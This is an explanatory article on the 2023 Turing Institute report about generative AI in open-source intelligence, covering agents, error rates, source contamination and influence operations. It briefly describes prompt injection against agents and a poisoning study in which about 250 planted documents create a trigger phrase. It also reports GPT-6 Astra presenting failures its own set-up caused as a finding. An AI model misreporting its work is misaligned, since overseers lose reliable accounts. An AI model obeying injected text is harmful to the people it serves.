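# Sarah Mercer on generative AI in open-source intelligence for national security

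## Sarah Mercer, the 2023 report and its subject

Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. She studies generative AI, which produces text, images or audio in reply to a user's request, and several of her publications concern its effects on national security. With four others, she wrote *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a report on that question from the Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Part of the report deals with open-source intelligence (OSINT), intelligence produced from publicly available information such as news, social media, public records and commercial satellite images. The report identifies real uses for generative AI in OSINT and advises UK agencies to keep a close human check on it.

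### Mercer's career and publications

Mercer came to language models from cyber security. She has more than twenty years' experience in that field, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on AI systems as a security risk inside organisations. In her own research at the Turing, she studies how well characters driven by a language model can imitate people, for instance whether they keep a consistent personality or make human-looking mistakes. She also gives CETaS technical help on generative AI. Biographies from 2023 to 2025 list her as Principal Researcher, while *Dr Sarah Mercer*, an undated profile on the website of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, lists her as Principal Research Engineer.

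Mercer's other work for CETaS includes *Welcome to Willowbrook*, a sole-authored article from December 2023 about a simulated village. She also co-wrote two CETaS papers on malicious use in 2024: *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, June) and *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, July). Her website lists a February 2025 CETaS article on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and an August 2025 preprint, *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, in which simulated people took a personality test.

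The website lists nothing on open-source intelligence. The nearest thing in Mercer's other work is a remark in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) that AI could strengthen the screening of job applicants by analysing large sets of open-source data. Mercer's public position on the subject therefore comes mainly from the joint report. Its five authors write collectively and credit their test of an AI agent on open-source research to the whole team, so the report's findings on open-source intelligence should not be attributed to Mercer in particular.

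### Open-source intelligence and its volume

Open-source intelligence is older than the internet. Janjeva, Harris and Byrne (2022), in *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security*, a joint paper from RUSI and CETaS, give as an early example the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, which the United States set up in 1941 to follow Axis propaganda. Two of the three later co-wrote the 2023 report, but Mercer had no part in the earlier paper. They distinguish the raw material, which they call publicly available information, from the intelligence that analysts make of it. The raw material includes news, social media and other user posts, satellite images and readings, data sold by commercial suppliers, and "grey" literature such as academic articles. Most of the people they consulted would include a public post showing Russian tanks on the move, but they disagreed about whether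 to include the most advanced and expensive commercial products.

On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, used open-source intelligence to work out that a Russian column was heading from Belgorod to the Ukrainian border before the news was widely public. A commercial satellite company had tipped them off that a body of Russian troops had no tents, a sign that it was about to move, and they followed traffic-jam alerts along 40 km of road on Google Maps. Google soon switched off live traffic data in Ukraine to protect people there, which shows that open sources can become unavailable.

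UK agencies cannot ignore open-source material, but there is a great deal of it. Janjeva, Harris and Byrne describe an exponential growth in data that strains the security community's ability to manage risk and respond to new threats. They also point out that the agencies are legally bound by the principles of necessity and proportionality, so if a public search engine can find a piece of information, they have a duty to use that rather than a more intrusive covert method. Hostile states add disinformation to the material the agencies have to sort through.

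The same paper found the agencies poorly equipped for this work. Over decades they had developed ways of checking, sorting and circulating secret information, but they had nothing as mature for open sources. Staff tended to trust a document more if it was labelled secret. Training lagged, spending on digital tools was too low, and parts of government did open-source work separately and defined it differently. These findings come from interviews with 34 people between January and March 2022. Because the study was unclassified, it could not examine in depth what the agencies could do at the time. The interviews are good evidence of what frustrated practitioners, but weaker evidence of how far behind the agencies were.

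The worry about volume persisted. According to a foreword to a report on AI and strategic decision-making (CETaS, 2024), without help in handling the material "we risk drowning in data" and missing new threats and trends.

### Where the reading gets done

Intelligence work runs in a loop of four stages, known as the intelligence cycle:

- Direction: a minister, commander or senior official sets the question.
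- Collection: staff gather material that may bear on it.
- Processing: analysts sort the material, check it, compare it with what they already have and work out what it means.
- Dissemination: the agency sends its assessment to the people who asked, who quite often come back with another question.

With open sources, collection can be as easy as running a search, and much of the difficulty is in processing. According to Janjeva and colleagues, an analyst at that stage usually goes through all the relevant sources, queries the texts, looks for themes across documents, and summarises a large volume of material for a decision-maker. The analyst also has to think laterally and consider what might have happened instead. Apart from that last part, much of this work is reading and summarising, and software had become surprisingly good at both by 2023.

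### How a language model writes, and why it invents things

That software is the large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The program adds one of the likelier tokens to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

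Training sets those likelihoods. A program gives the model stretches of real text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the prediction is off. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the chatbot obliging. According to the 2023 report, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 110 million parameters and was trained on about a billion tokens, while GPT-4, released in 2023, had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens.

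This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. As Mercer and Watson put it, such systems take in what is on the internet and "generate plausible responses using statistics". A plausible sentence is often true because much of the training text is true. Where that text is thin or contradictory, the most likely continuation may be false but just as fluent. The result is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Martin and Mercer give the example of a model that is asked for books on AI security and recommends a nonexistent book by a real author who writes on a similar subject. Such errors are a particular problem for intelligence analysts because an invented source looks real until someone tries to find it.

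Models improved a great deal after 2023. By 2025 developers were selling "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Martin and Mercer credit them with better accuracy in mathematics and coding. The steps still come from statistical prediction, so they are not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. Martin and Mercer add that better training data can make hallucinations rarer, but that the models of 2025 still produced them, and most commercial models presented unreliable answers as confidently as reliable ones.

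### What an agent adds

An LLM on its own can draw only on its training and what the user types in. A language agent is a system in which an LLM plans steps, uses tools such as web search, and acts on the results. Suppose an analyst wants to know who owns a shipping company. The LLM drafts a plan, and the surrounding software runs the first search and gives the results to the LLM as new text. The LLM uses them to write the next step, perhaps a search for a director's name that has just turned up, and the loop continues until there is enough information for an answer. The software also keeps a memory of earlier steps, so the work can continue beyond a single exchange.

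In open-source work, the system's answer can rest on pages published that morning, which an analyst can open and check. But the system now also takes actions, and a mistake at an early step can affect every later one. The technology was still experimental when Janjeva and colleagues wrote about it. Their examples are AutoGPT, BabyAGI and GPTEngineer, frameworks in which a model prompts itself until it finishes a task or gets stuck. In 2025 Martin and Mercer called agentic AI "the latest big thing", and by late 2026 the leading models routinely worked as agents, alone or in teams.

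### How the authors worked

Janjeva and colleagues published the report on 15 December 2023. Mercer wrote it with Ardi Janjeva and Alexander Harris, CETaS and Turing researchers on security and technology; Alexander Kasprzyk, a mathematician from the University of Nottingham; and Anna Gausen, a doctoral student who studied the effects of recommendation algorithms on social media.

Between June and September 2023, the team held interviews and focus groups with 50 people from universities, civil society, government and industry. It chose the first participants for what they knew (purposive sampling) and found others through them (snowball sampling). The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone got broadly the same questions, with room to follow up on a speciality. The team then sorted its notes into themes. Participants spoke anonymously and did not represent their employers.

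The findings also draw on three other sources. The team reviewed the literature, including work on the opportunities and limits of generative AI in intelligence. In October, CETaS held a half-day, invitation-only workshop on language models and terrorism, which the report uses mainly in its pages on radicalisation. The team also used two technical case studies. For the first, commissioned for the report, they assessed projects on the code-sharing site GitHub against fixed criteria, then chose and tested an agent called LLM_OSINT. The second reused an existing simulation of human behaviour.

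The study's fifty well-chosen participants can show what informed opinion in the UK was in the summer of 2023, which worries recurred, and where specialists disagreed. They were not drawn at random, and snowball sampling tends to bring in people who already know one another, so the share of them who held a view is weak evidence of the share of analysts who do. Anonymity probably made the interviews franker, but it also means that when an "industry representative" praises LLMs for analysis, the reader cannot tell whether that person sells them. The OSINT case study is a working demonstration, so it can show that such an agent is feasible. It cannot show how often the agent gets a fact wrong or how many hours it saves, because the published account includes no count of runs or errors, and no human analyst did the same task for comparison.

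The report had four research questions, on the risks of generative AI, telling synthetic media from human work, safeguards in the AI supply chain, and regulation. None was about how well the tools serve an intelligence analyst. The chapter on intelligence is substantial but somewhat peripheral in a study of threats.

The 2023 report acknowledges that its team had no dedicated legal expertise and so gave the legal status of generative AI a more limited treatment. The omission matters because UK agencies would have to operate the technology under legal authorisations, and the report names the subject as one for future research.

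### The judgement they reached

Janjeva and colleagues conclude that the role of generative AI in intelligence analysis is "best understood as enhancing individual productivity". It could help an analyst at every stage of the intelligence cycle, so long as people check its output often. They cite the chief data scientist of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, who had already described productivity as the best current use of LLMs. They found the tools of 2023 "too unreliable and error-prone" for the highest-stakes work. In practice this excluded any task in which the system would have to make a decision itself or an agency must be able to explain the result to its oversight bodies.

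Of the two exclusions, the one based on unreliability dates faster, because it rests on a finding about GPT-4 and its contemporaries that has to be tested again with each new generation of models. The demand for an explanation is harder to satisfy, because a model can become far more accurate while an overseer still cannot trace how it reached a particular answer.

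## The case for using generative AI on open sources

Without language models, an agency's analysts read some open-source material closely and never reach the rest. Janjeva and colleagues argue for generative AI mainly on grounds of productivity, but their case is strongest as an answer to this backlog, because using a tool that makes many mistakes can still be better than leaving material unread.

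Suppose 1,000 posts about a border region arrive overnight, 20 of them matter, and an analyst has time to read 200. An analyst who picks at random will find about four of the 20. If a model selects the 200 and includes 15 of the important ones, the analyst finds nearly four times as many in the same amount of reading, but still misses a quarter of them. These numbers are made up, and real analysts do better than random picking because they already have keyword searches and trusted accounts. A model is only worth having if it does better than those methods. The argument also covers only the selection of posts. An analyst can check any post the model picked, but can learn what it missed only by reading the other 800.

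### Uses at each stage of the intelligence cycle

Most of the gain would come in processing, where analysts do the bulk of their reading. A model can summarise a long document or a large batch of short ones, and an analyst can question the whole collection in ordinary language without guessing which keywords the writers used. Palantir, Scale AI and other companies already had products for analysts that did this in 2023, and one industry interviewee hoped that LLMs would help with an old complaint, that analysts are "fact-poor and opinion-rich". The amount of text that fits into one prompt has also grown quickly. Janjeva and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, which could take in about 300 pages at once. By 2025 Google and OpenAI were both selling models with roughly eight times that capacity.

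The US Department of Defense, which was testing several commercial tools, gave the most concrete figure. Several staff could spend hours or even days on a request for information to one part of the military, and in one test an AI tool completed a request in ten minutes. That is a large time saving if the answer was right, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

When collecting intelligence, analysts can use the tools to search pictures as well as text. The company Synthetaic combined its image-search tool with satellite pictures from Planet, a commercial operator, to find objects within hours. The tool's creator drew a picture by hand to teach it to look for the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, so it didn't need labelled examples.

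Janjeva and colleagues offer less on direction. Robert Dover, a scholar of intelligence, suggests in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that a model can help to shape research questions at this stage, and then refine an assessment through a back-and-forth with the analyst. He also rates LLMs as good at drawing together public material and spotting outliers, but open to manipulation by adversaries.

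The claims made for generative AI in dissemination are modest. Models can produce first drafts, and the trade association techUK lists simpler uses in *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, such as proofreading emails and automating repetitive tasks. Janjeva and colleagues cite GCHQ's chief data scientist and a co-author, who did not expect agencies to trust an LLM with a finished intelligence report for the foreseeable future.

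### The devil's advocate and Payne's test

A user can also tell a model to answer in a role. Janjeva and colleagues suggest countering groupthink by having the model play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the team believes. This is attractive because asking a program for objections carries almost none of the social risk of disagreeing with colleagues. But the objections are not independent evidence, because the model learned from much the same published commentary that the analysts have read and may repeat their shared assumptions.

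Janjeva and colleagues take their main example of role-play from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had an LLM play an all-source intelligence analyst, who draws on every kind of intelligence, and consider a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The model's training data stopped before the invasion of February 2022, so Payne could compare its answers with what happened. The answers gave weight to Putin's personal beliefs and tolerance of risk. They described an invasion as risky, with some prospect of success in the short term but more difficulty later because of foreign opposition, popular resistance and a possible insurgency. Janjeva and colleagues place this assessment near the middle of expert opinion at the time.

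Payne gives more detail in *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas that appears to describe the same test. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021. Nine times out of ten, the model rated an invasion "likely", a term from UK intelligence assessments that Payne translates as 60 to 79 per cent.

Many specialists thought a full invasion unlikely, so this forecast was better than theirs, but it is very weak evidence of the tool's judgement. A forecast of 70 per cent is only 1.4 times the probability that a coin toss would give (0.7 divided by 0.5). The ten runs all concern one event, so they are not ten separate tests. Payne also picked a war that had already happened. A model that answered "likely" to every military build-up would have passed, but it would have been wrong in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and did not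 invade. Someone would have to test a model on dozens of crises, including many that did not lead to war, and count its right and wrong answers to find out whether its judgement is good.

The model's answer on the early fighting was less impressive. Russia failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine within about six weeks, which few specialists had expected. That answer was close to the specialists' consensus and wrong in the same way, which weakens the case for using the model as a devil's advocate.

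The test also has little to do with processing, the stage at which Janjeva and colleagues place it. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks explains that open sources clearly showed Russia's build-up, and the difficulty was judging intent. To judge intent, an analyst has to look for steps that a country would take only if it meant to invade. Payne's model had no evidence of any such steps from the winter of 2021–22. It relied on general knowledge, so the test cannot show whether a model can interpret fresh evidence well.

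The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a more cautious use for such answers in *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025). Analysts would treat each model's output as a data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence.

### Teams of agents

Janjeva and colleagues also imagine a team of language agents, each specialising in an area such as cyber threats, counterterrorism or geopolitics. Together they would go through open sources, make preliminary risk assessments and pass hypotheses to human analysts, who would still make the decisions. Collection and processing would run continuously, without waiting for an analyst to start a search.

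Their precedent is ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents act as designer, programmer and tester. Its developers gave it seventy requests, and it could finish a program in under seven minutes for less than a dollar, though with some errors. Errors in software are often easier to catch than errors in a hypothesis about a terrorist group, because a broken program often fails as soon as somebody runs it.

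### The test of llm_osint

For evidence on open-source work itself, the team tried out llm_osint, an agent that the programmer Shrivu Shankar had put on GitHub to demonstrate what LLMs could do. The user supplies a name, and the agent builds a dossier on that person:

1. It searches the web for an overview, such as the person's age, education and employment.
2. From those results, the LLM writes more detailed questions to suit the person. For a celebrity it looks for reviews of recent work or signs of upcoming work, and for a politician it looks at earlier posts and voting history.
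3. It searches again, using a scraping tool that copies text from web pages.
4. It compiles the dossier, and the user can then ask questions about the person.

Janjeva and colleagues call the system "simple and effective". Its results were current, and using it required no coding skills. They also liked that the user's assumptions did not limit the search. An analyst who doesn't know that a politician once sat on a company's board will not think to look for the company, whereas the agent writes its second round of questions after it has the first results.

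The agent could recover from some failures. The scraping tool occasionally produced errors or returned old stored results. In one run, the agent searched for information about a man's pets and got his age instead. The LLM's next output included a note that the result seemed incorrect, and the agent ran a more explicit search. In another, the results contained nothing about pets, so the agent tried a different search term. The team concluded that such a system could help gather sources for the first draft of a dossier, but could equally help an attacker write personalised messages.

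### A follower count of "2.6M to 8.4M"

One of the agent's answers contained an error that is easy to miss. It reported that an actor's Instagram account had "a follower base ranging from 2.6M to 8.4M (varying reports)". The lower number came from a source several years old and the higher one from a recent source, but the agent merged them without taking the dates into account. Janjeva and colleagues remark that a human analyst would not have missed a "last updated" check.

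That check takes a minute or two. An analyst would first look for the date on each page. Because a recently edited page may still repeat an old number, the analyst would then open the Instagram profile, which displays the current count, and perhaps look for an archived copy from the time of the older source. The dossier would then give about 8.4 million followers on the day of the check, up from 2.6 million in the year the older source appeared.

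The agent's version is misleading because readers normally take a range to mean that the true figure lies somewhere between the two ends, and here it lay at or near the top. A reader who took the midpoint, 5.5 million, would be about a third too low. "Varying reports" suggests that the sources disagree, when both may have been right when they were written. The range also leaves out the most interesting fact in the material, that the actor's following had more than tripled.

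The same mistake is harmless with an actor's fan base but could matter a great deal with soldiers. Suppose an old report lists 2,600 troops at a base and a new one lists 8,400. Combining them as "2,600 to 8,400 troops (varying reports)" reads like a vague estimate of a steady garrison and hides the build-up, which is what a warning analyst is looking for.

The agent searched again when a result plainly failed to answer the question, as with the pets, but not when it found an outdated number, because the number still answered the question. A sample email that the team had the tool write to Alan Turing makes a cruder date error by offering Charles Babbage, who died in 1871, as a wartime referee. A developer could reduce the problem by storing a date with every fact and instructing the model never to merge figures from different years. Janjeva and colleagues do not report trying this.

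The team reported no error count and no comparison with a human analyst, so readers cannot tell whether the mistaken follower count was a rare slip or one of many. The team also tried only one tool, and the actor was an easy subject because fans and journalists keep public pages up to date. People who interest an intelligence agency may share a name with hundreds of others or try to stay off the web. The test does show that in 2023 a free tool could do a rough version of an analyst's first round of searching, and that some of its mistakes looked just like real findings.

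### What agencies have adopted since

By 2026 an analyst no longer needed a project from GitHub to do this. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists online research and drafting summaries among the everyday tasks the model can handle. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

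Agencies had started before that. In September 2023 the CIA announced that it had built its own ChatGPT-style tool to sift what it called an "avalanche of public information", and planned to share it with other US intelligence agencies. This is the public example closest to what Janjeva and colleagues recommend. Two months earlier Sir Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had said that staff were combining their own skills with AI and bulk data to disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia. In September 2024 Moore and Bill Burns, then the CIA's director, wrote a joint article in the Financial Times. Drawing on that article, Maruccia reported in *The CIA and MI6 are now using generative AI for modern espionage* that both agencies were using generative AI.

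The push to adopt AI sped up in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had to move fast and could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology. By September, Collins (2026) reported in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were all changing their practices to adopt AI quickly. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change, American intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they notice.

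China is interested too. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found a Chinese defence contractor claiming to have supplied the People's Liberation Army with an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek. The contractor has a commercial interest in making this claim.

All this is good evidence that agencies expect the tools to be useful, but much weaker evidence that the tools improve assessments. Directors want to be seen keeping up, and a rival's adoption puts pressure on an agency whether or not the rival has benefited.

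### Tests of AI on research work

*OSINT Clinic* (2024) is a co-design study in which researchers worked with open-source investigators to determine how generative AI could fit into their investigations. It supports part of the 2023 case, finding that AI can help analysts who struggle to verify unreliable sources. It also finds that AI falls short of the trust and confidentiality that sensitive work demands. That is a practical obstacle for an intelligence agency, because an analyst who types a target's name into an outside company's chatbot reveals to that company whom the agency is investigating.

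The most careful recent measurements come from outside intelligence work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, which includes data analysis, planning research and writing up results. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked each output against the points they would expect a human employee to meet. The two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

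That does not mean the models saved 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, and that somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

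One of the failures closely resembles the follower count. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the amount of text each model could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them. The equivalent in open-source work would be an agent that reports a network has gone quiet after its scraper fails to load a fifth of the accounts.

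Newer models did better in November, but the problem remained. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

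The last of these weaknesses matters most for intelligence. In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand over the work of observing and making sense of the world because they cannot do it first-hand. A minister who never sees the sources depends on someone else to choose what matters in them. A model that summarises 300 pages accurately but leaves out the one important paragraph has failed at that job, and the minister could not tell from the summary that anything was missing.

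The November results also contain the best support for the 2023 case. Two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Epoch usually studies data centres through satellite images, permits and other public records, so this is probably the closest of its tasks to open-source intelligence. The results give less support to the idea of agent teams. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so an agency that had one agent check another's hypotheses could not assume that the checker would choose the better one.

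## The case for caution: errors, contaminated sources and hostile use

When software builds each summary on earlier summaries, a small mistake can grow. Mercer encountered this problem in Willowbrook, the simulated village whose inhabitants were language agents. The villagers did no intelligence work, but Janjeva and colleagues used the simulation as the second case study in the 2023 report.

### Two accounts of one breakfast

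An agent in Willowbrook had only the information that the software put into each prompt. This included its "memories", which were short past-tense sentences about what it had done, seen and discussed. After a conversation, the LLM wrote a separate summary for each participant, and the software stored each summary as that agent's memory.

Prompt drift is the growth of an ambiguity or error as a system builds each new output on its earlier ones. Mercer gives the example of two agents, Pedro and Maya, who talked about breakfast. Pedro's summary recorded that they had decided on pancakes and berries, and that Maya had said she would make the bacon crispy. Maya's summary recorded that they had eaten the pancakes and that the bacon had been crispy. The LLM treated both memories as fact when it chose what the agents did next, so the ambiguity about whether they had eaten spread into later events.

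Mercer greatly reduced the problem by having the LLM first write one general summary of the conversation, then reword it from each participant's point of view. GPT-4 was more accurate at rewording a sentence than at summarising a conversation twice.

Chained summaries of open sources could fail in the same way, although this is an inference that neither Mercer nor Janjeva and colleagues tested. Suppose a newspaper reports that a ministry has agreed to send two battalions to a port. One agent's summary changes this slightly to "is sending", a second agent shortens that to "sent", and the morning briefing wrongly places two battalions at the port.

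If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of ten). At 99 per cent per step, the figure is about 90 per cent. Real systems can do better because an agent sometimes notices a bad result, and an open-source agent can reopen the original page, which Pedro and Maya could not do.

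Every simulated hour in Willowbrook, the LLM condensed each agent's memories and sometimes glossed over irregularities. Mercer found this useful because it kept the village coherent. It would be more dangerous in an intelligence agency, where analysts need to see the irregularities because a conflict between two accounts may be the first sign that one of them is a lie.

Newer models still carry early mistakes into later steps. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra lost answers because of its own set-up, then treated the missing answers as a finding.

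### Measured error rates

Some of the most useful error counts come from journalists, because they check sources for a living. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Some 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading citation, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems.

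Sourcing errors were more common than factual ones. An answer can be true even when the page it links to does not support it, but an analyst cannot responsibly use a statement without being able to trace it to a source.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, tested only how well AI search tools identify sources. They gave eight tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. The extracts were easy to trace, because the researchers had chosen ones whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

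Both studies tested consumer products from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. An agency's own tool, searching a fixed collection of documents, might also do much better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what an analyst would see in late 2026. An agency could still use the same method, having its own staff mark a few hundred answers and score facts and citations separately.

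### False material in the sources

A model that summarises its sources perfectly will still mislead if the sources are false. Source contamination means the entry of false or machine-made material into the open sources, or the training data, on which analysis relies. Janjeva and colleagues don't use the term, but they describe several parts of the problem:

- Invented citations: ChatGPT produced references to nonexistent Guardian articles. If this became common, readers could no longer treat a citation as a sign of authority.
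- Volume: propagandists usually push a few fixed narratives, and LLMs can produce masses of text in support of them. Careless commercial use adds more, such as the apparently AI-written foraging guides on Amazon that misidentified deadly mushrooms.
- Poisoned training data: nobody can know everything in an LLM's training set, so an attacker can hide material there. In one experiment that they cite, as few as 100 planted examples made a model treat a chosen phrase as consistently negative.

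These points appear in the parts of the report about elections, cyber security and careless adoption. Janjeva and colleagues do not discuss how the false material could affect an analyst's work. They end their discussion of language agents by calling for "reliable data sources", but do not explain there how an agency would recognise one. They also describe prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model receives, and illustrate it with a fraudulent bank transfer. An agent that gathers open-source intelligence is vulnerable to the same attack, because it reads web pages that its targets may have written.

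Later work has strengthened the warning about training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, about 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. But gibberish is easy to spot, and the experiment did not test whether so few documents could plant a believable falsehood.

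The evidence on planted propaganda is more disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of how ten chatbots handled 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in huge quantities. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of 450 answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5 per cent of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8 per cent.

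Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to spread it would. Two thirds of its prompts invited a false answer, so 33 per cent is too high an estimate for ordinary users. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly where better sources were scarce, which they took as evidence against deliberate manipulation of the models.

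The lower figure is less reassuring for intelligence analysts than for most people, because analysts often ask about obscure places and people. Few reliable outlets cover these subjects, so a planted article has the least competition there.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a recent example of a polluted source. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently based in Iran, whose operators had invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names, dated from July 2025 to October 2026, in roughly a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets. OpenAI could not identify the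 operators, but thought they might be a firm working for hire.

One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column, published under that name in a small Florida newspaper, that warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. Similar pieces appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, and in the London-based Middle East Monitor.

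If an analyst had asked an agent in September 2026 how American commentators viewed the war, the agent might have found Hoskins in all three outlets and described Hoskins as a recurring American commentator. One group of operators had supplied all three, so the outlets were not independent evidence that the writer was real. Checking the column's facts would not have revealed the false author, because an opinion piece by a false author can still be accurate in every detail.

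Publication also meant more at some outlets than at others. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Hoskins posts on Daily Kos were in a community section where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts in advance. Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. An agent that counts mentions would give the two outlets the same weight unless its developer had instructed it otherwise.

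Checking the author would have been more likely to work. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that another of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The name is common, so a match would prove little, but it would be a good reason to look for any trace of the man outside his own articles and profiles.

The Russian operation that OpenAI reported the same day is harder to detect. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original human work, so a detector of AI-written text would not have flagged it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described the International Burke Institute, a think tank with misattributed academic research,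 as the "core" of a Russian influence operation. Reports from research institutes are part of the grey literature that open-source analysts use routinely.

### Distribution and detection

Some people interviewed for the 2023 report doubted that generative AI would change disinformation much. A government representative told Janjeva and colleagues that a state does not need it, because the hard part is building the infrastructure to get material into the right places. The sceptics also pointed out that authorities usually detect a campaign by its behaviour, such as links between accounts, which better prose does not hide.

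Much of the later evidence fits their view. The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI said both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had described hostile users adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI called a Chinese campaign against dissent "resource-intensive" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), so AI had not removed the need for staff and money.

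The planted articles are a partial exception. NPR reports that stories in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did, and one of the Iranian operation's outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. To get into such an outlet, the operators had to persuade an editor, who judges mainly by the pitch and the writing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. If Linvill is right, AI-generated text helped with distribution. This remains one specialist's judgement, because there is no version of the campaign without AI for comparison.

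Detection by behaviour also helps AI companies more than it helps analysts. OpenAI could see the Persian-language prompts and the connections through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but an analyst reading the Florida newspaper could not. The articles had been appearing for about fifteen months when OpenAI published its findings.

### What a mistake costs each side

Janjeva and colleagues argue that unreliable AI favours attackers. They lose little if a piece of malware fails or a deepfake is unconvincing, whereas a similar error by a defender could cause a serious security breach. If a fraudster sends 10,000 messages and one in a thousand works, ten people are defrauded and the 9,990 failures do the fraudster almost no harm. If an agency's tool writes 10,000 statements and gets one in a thousand wrong, ten false statements enter the agency's files, and any of them might lead officers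 to the wrong person.

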